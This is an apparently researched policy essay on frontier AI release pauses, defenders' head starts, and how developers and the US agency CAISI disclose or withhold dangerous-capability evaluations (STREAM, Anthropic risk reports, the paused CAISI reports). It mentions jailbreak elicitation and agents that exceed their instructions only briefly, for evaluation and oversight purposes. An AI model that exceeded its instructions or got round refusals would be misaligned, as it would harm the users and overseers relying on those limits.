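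The condition concerns the filters, not what the models can do. A pause on general release also seems to allow access for vetted users, so defenders might still get a new model while the public waits. Anthropic would then return to roughly the approach it took with Mythos Preview.

Amodei also addressed Anthropic's internal use of its models, which a release pause does not restrict. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The release pause will cost Anthropic sales if customers turn to competitors, and it protects the public less if those competitors release equally capable models with weaker filters.

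### How long a head start lasts

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use the new abilities before they become widely available. Sceptics reply that cheaper and open-weight models catch up so quickly that restricting the most capable models achieves little and mostly inconveniences honest users.

The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Suppose that defenders with early access fix half of the remaining dangerous flaws every eight weeks, including the time users take to install updates. After $t$ weeks, the share they have fixed is

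$$1-2^{-t/8}.$$

In an invented example, defenders complete 29% of repairs with a four-week head start and 75% with 16 weeks. This illustrates that a temporary restriction can be well worth having, but that a short one achieves little when repairs are slow.

The sceptics have good evidence about weak targets. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview on these within weeks, and cheap supporting software closed the gap between models in Booz Allen's test. An attacker who wants to break into a neglected network probably doesn't need the best model, so withholding it won't protect that network for long.

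Hardened targets are different, because both Astra models got through UK AISI's hardened range and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. For a while, at least, a few models could get through defences that others could not. Defenders of banks, power grids and widely used software can use that time well, because they have the staff to act on what a model finds.

If competitors catch up, the restrictions themselves could also weaken. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions would slow the decline in safeguards, but several companies following the same rule could still weaken theirs one after another.

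The case for early access is therefore good for important, well-defended systems, but weak for everyone else unless they get the fixes too. A delay would do more good if the developer chose partners whose repairs protect the most people, such as the maintainers of widely used open-source software, and based the length of the delay on how quickly users install those repairs.

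## What is published, what is withheld and what outsiders can check

Outsiders can't rerun most of the tests behind these release decisions, because they don't have the unreleased model, the private questions or a version of the model without safeguards. They can judge whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence, but only as far as the developer publishes that evidence. Some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, but developers also leave out a lot that isn't.

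### Which details would help an attacker

For each part of an evaluation, a developer can ask whether an attacker who read it could do anything they couldn't do before.

| Part of the evaluation | What is usually safe to publish | What outsiders can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The actor, their resources and the kind of harm, but not the detailed route | Whether the test measures the right danger |
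| Test questions | An example or two with the dangerous parts blacked out | How hard and how relevant the test is |
| Model answers | Their length and the kinds of mistakes in them | Whether the graders were right |
| Grading rules | Who graded, how, and how often they agreed, but not the answer key | Whether the marks mean much |
| Sample sizes | Everything | How much of the result could be luck |
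| Baselines | Everything except the answers themselves | Whether a score is high |
| Elicitation effort | Budgets, tools, number of attempts and which safeguards were off, but not prompts that defeat safeguards | Whether a low score means low ability |
| Scores | Overall results with margins of error | How able the model is |
| Final judgement | The conclusion, the main reasons and any serious disagreement | Whether the decision follows from the tests |

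Most facts about method pass this check. Publishing the number of questions in a test wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, and readers need that number to interpret a score. If a model answers 60% of 30 dangerous questions, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 42% to 78%. With 300 questions, it runs from about 54% to 66%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes one private test set well and another poorly. The first is a set of 30 malicious hacking requests. The report prints none of them, but it describes the kinds of activity they cover and explains that CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective. The second is a set of sensitive biological questions. The report doesn't say how many there are, although that number would be just as harmless to publish.

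CAISI also avoided grading the biological answers for accuracy. It measured only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave. Results like these are safer to publish but less informative, because a model that confidently gave useless instructions would look more dangerous than it was.

Developers need to be more careful about publishing scores than sample sizes. An overall score shows that a model is good at biology, which an attacker could find out by using it, but a separate score for each stage of an attack would show where the model helps most. Developers can also disclose how many tokens and attempts they allowed during elicitation without revealing the wording that got past the model's refusals.

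### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a common checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded the test, how they tried to draw out the model's full abilities, how the model performed, the baseline for comparison and the developer's interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

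The standard lets developers black out detailed information on acquiring such weapons or completing critical steps of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens, because it treats these as hazardous. In one sample entry, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen and every laboratory step, but a reader can still see the type of task, the length of a good answer and the question's difficulty, which is about average. A developer that has to withhold more than that loses no points if it gives the details to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and prints that body's statement about them.

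Developers should also state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. For example, a developer might register in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, while a higher score would only call for more testing. Committing in advance makes it harder for the developer to explain away an awkward result.

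The first version of the reporting standard covers question sets and other automated tests. It does not set full standards for red-teaming or human trials, which have mattered most in the closest decisions about biological risk. It also grades the reporting rather than the test, so a developer could get full marks for completely describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning of what can happen when companies supply the evidence for their own safety claims. A disclosure checklist wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, though, because a company can report falsified figures in the correct format.

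### What the 2025 reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts 23 criteria rather than the standard's 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the criterion at least in part. No report met any of the other seven, even in part. Those seven include giving an example question, describing elicitation fully and specifying what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

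Individual tests met far fewer criteria than that combined total. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Some of the gaps could easily mislead a reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which looks like no progress, but it used an easier format in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio tested both models in its harder all-or-nothing format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but a warning that the easier format might hide differences would have helped.

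Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The expert scores were already public, so secrecy can't explain why Google DeepMind didn't include them.

The comparison has limits. All three developers wrote their reports before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues chose those reports because they were among the most detailed available. The three graders also helped write the standard, although they let the companies challenge their marks. Reporting has since improved in places. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed what result it had decided in advance to consider notable in its virology protocol trial with Claude Mythos Preview. But it still hasn't specified what combination of results would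 put a model over CB-2, so one of the seven gaps remains open for the most important decision.

### Who sees Anthropic's unredacted reports

Anthropic's rules for its periodic risk reports let it redact text to comply with the law or a contract, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from the public or protect someone's privacy, and they leave room for other reasons. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, so readers at least know that something is missing. This promise does not cover system cards, where readers often can't tell whether a missing figure is secret or was overlooked.

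At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final risk report without redactions, and all staff with ordinary internal clearance receive a version with very few. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. With so many informed readers, a plainly false claim would be hard to conceal. But these readers all work for the company and many presumably own shares in it, so they are better placed to catch dishonesty than to question an optimistic judgement that most of their colleagues accept.

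The policy sets stricter conditions for external reviewers. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to preserve its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days, including whether the redactions are reasonable. They may criticise the company as long as they keep its confidential information secret.

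These are good terms, but Anthropic is rarely obliged to offer them. An outside review is mandatory only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so significant that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. A model could therefore cross CB-2 without a mandatory outside review of that finding.

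Reviewers' comments may also come too late to influence the decision, because the chief executive approves a risk report before it goes to the board, and reviewers may receive it up to a week after the board does. Anthropic says it will try to move reviews earlier. Reviewers also couldn't see classified results, such as what the nuclear weapons agency learned from testing Claude, because the law would forbid Anthropic from sharing them.

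### Checking the Mythos 5.1 decision from outside

The independent reviewers examined Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they could not check whether the evidence Anthropic had published was accurate or complete.

Anthropic had published enough about one automated test, an RNA design task, for the reviewers to dispute how it compared the model with people. People could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which cost $50 at public prices. The reviewers valued a specialist's time at roughly $150 to $250 an hour, which makes a person's work worth $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. The reviewers themselves estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and they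 suspected that the model could have scored higher with a larger budget.

Equal spending isn't obviously the right standard, since the team in the CB-2 scenario might have millions of dollars and would spend more than $50. How the score rises with the budget matters more, and the reviewers asked Anthropic to publish this or justify its limit. Their suspicion that a larger budget would raise the score is reasonable, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it used up its token budget in UK AISI's cyber tests. However, a higher RNA score would probably not have reversed the decision, because Anthropic relied mainly on experts' opinions of the model's ideas and judgement.

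The reviewers could assess those expert opinions much less thoroughly. They knew that three experts had rated the model's help with chemical weapons, but could say only that some of the exercises "may involve fewer than ten experts". Full transcripts would have let them judge whether the experts pushed the model hard enough and rated it fairly, but transcripts of people planning weapons are clearly hazardous to publish. A table of the number of experts in each exercise, their fields and their individual ratings would have shown how much the experts disagreed without creating that hazard.

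The lack of independent testing worried the reviewers most. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risks, although it had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as what it might do autonomously. American testing bodies may have run chemical or biological tests, since they reportedly had access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, but the public can't learn from tests that weren't disclosed.

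The reviewers recommended that Anthropic let a third party see all the private data behind its decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. They pointed to SecureBio's work on a recent Anthropic risk report as a model. Such a review would address most of their complaints. But SecureBio has also built virology tests with Anthropic, and there may be few organisations with this expertise that don't already work with a major developer.

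### The halt to CAISSI's public reports

CAISI could do some of this checking for the public, because developers give it unreleased models and versions with fewer safeguards. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, 2026 that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The Journal's unnamed sources expected the centre to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

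The White House did not publicly explain the decision. A spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so a dispute over who should be in charge may also have contributed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that in May the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

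Senators from both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (U.S. Senate, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. On August 3, five Democratic senators sent a broader letter asking what public standards the administration uses to restrict models and whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking (U.S. Senate, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

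Ten days later, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department exactly why it had blocked the reports. He also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan called for it to study them and publish "as appropriate". The July report on GLM-5.2 fits his complaint, since it covers the model's abilities, security and safeguards but has no section on propaganda.

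The centre has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press story on ABC News in November said it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of the centre's publications since June includes work on three Chinese models, one of them tested jointly with UK AISI. The centre has also continued to write guidance. In October it helped produce NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions, including sharing information publicly.

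The centre is also writing advice on how to report tests. Early in 2026 it sought comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. On November 24 it opened NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until February 22, 2027.

The public is missing reports on the leading American models, and few were published even before the June instruction. The latest one on NIST's list appears to be from a joint test with the British institute, done when the American centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The instruction therefore seems to have ended a practice that had almost stopped, just as models were becoming much more dangerous.

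Security can't be the whole explanation for the halt. CAISI's July report compares GLM-5.2's hacking scores with those of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which CAISI tested with some safeguards disabled. On the public benchmark ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If officials had thought publishing any such score was dangerous, they would presumably have removed these. They may have better reasons to withhold detailed findings or results for unreleased models, but they could still disclose how many tests the centre ran and under what conditions.

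The pause also looks less temporary than it did in June. The White House finalised its unpublished testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By late November, NIST had still listed no new report devoted to an American model.

### Substitutes for publication

Someone other than the developer can sometimes check details that have to stay secret. Outside the responsible agencies, only reviewers with security clearances could examine Restricted Data or the NSA's hacking benchmark. The public would have to trust the agency to choose independent reviewers, show them everything and let them criticise it. The last would be the hardest, because a reviewer may not be able to describe a fault without revealing a secret. An agency could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on unclassified questions for reviewers to answer publicly,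 such as whether the test had enough tasks and whether the testers repeated them.

Developers can also share findings confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum. This suits urgent problems, since a company can warn its rivals about a weakness without telling attackers. Rival developers have the skill to spot a poor test, and some would want to point it out. But they all have an interest in avoiding public alarm and stricter rules, and a company whose own tests have the same fault has a reason to keep quiet. Outsiders must trust members to share bad results as well as good ones, and to act on what they learn.

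Keeping a test set private only stops developers from training on the questions. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On its own private programming test, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Readers can't see that test, so they have to trust that it was fair. CAISI also ran public tests and reproduced Z.ai's results on two of them, a check that anyone with the model can repeat. This suggests that CAISI set the model up properly, but it can't show that the private questions were good.

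Summaries agreed between a company and a government agency can draw on the most secret evidence, as the accounts of Anthropic's nuclear classifier do. They also require the most trust from readers, because both sides took part in the work and either may be able to keep out an embarrassing sentence. Even if every summary is accurate, selective publication can mislead readers. Suppose 100 tests produce 50 reassuring results and 50 worrying ones, and the two sides publish summaries of 45 of the reassuring results but only 15 of the worrying ones. Three-quarters of the published summaries would then be reassuring.

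A company and an agency could remove much of this bias by promising, before testing starts, to publish a short notice about every test. If they couldn't agree on a conclusion, the notice could give only the model, the subject, the number of tasks and the fact that they had not agreed.
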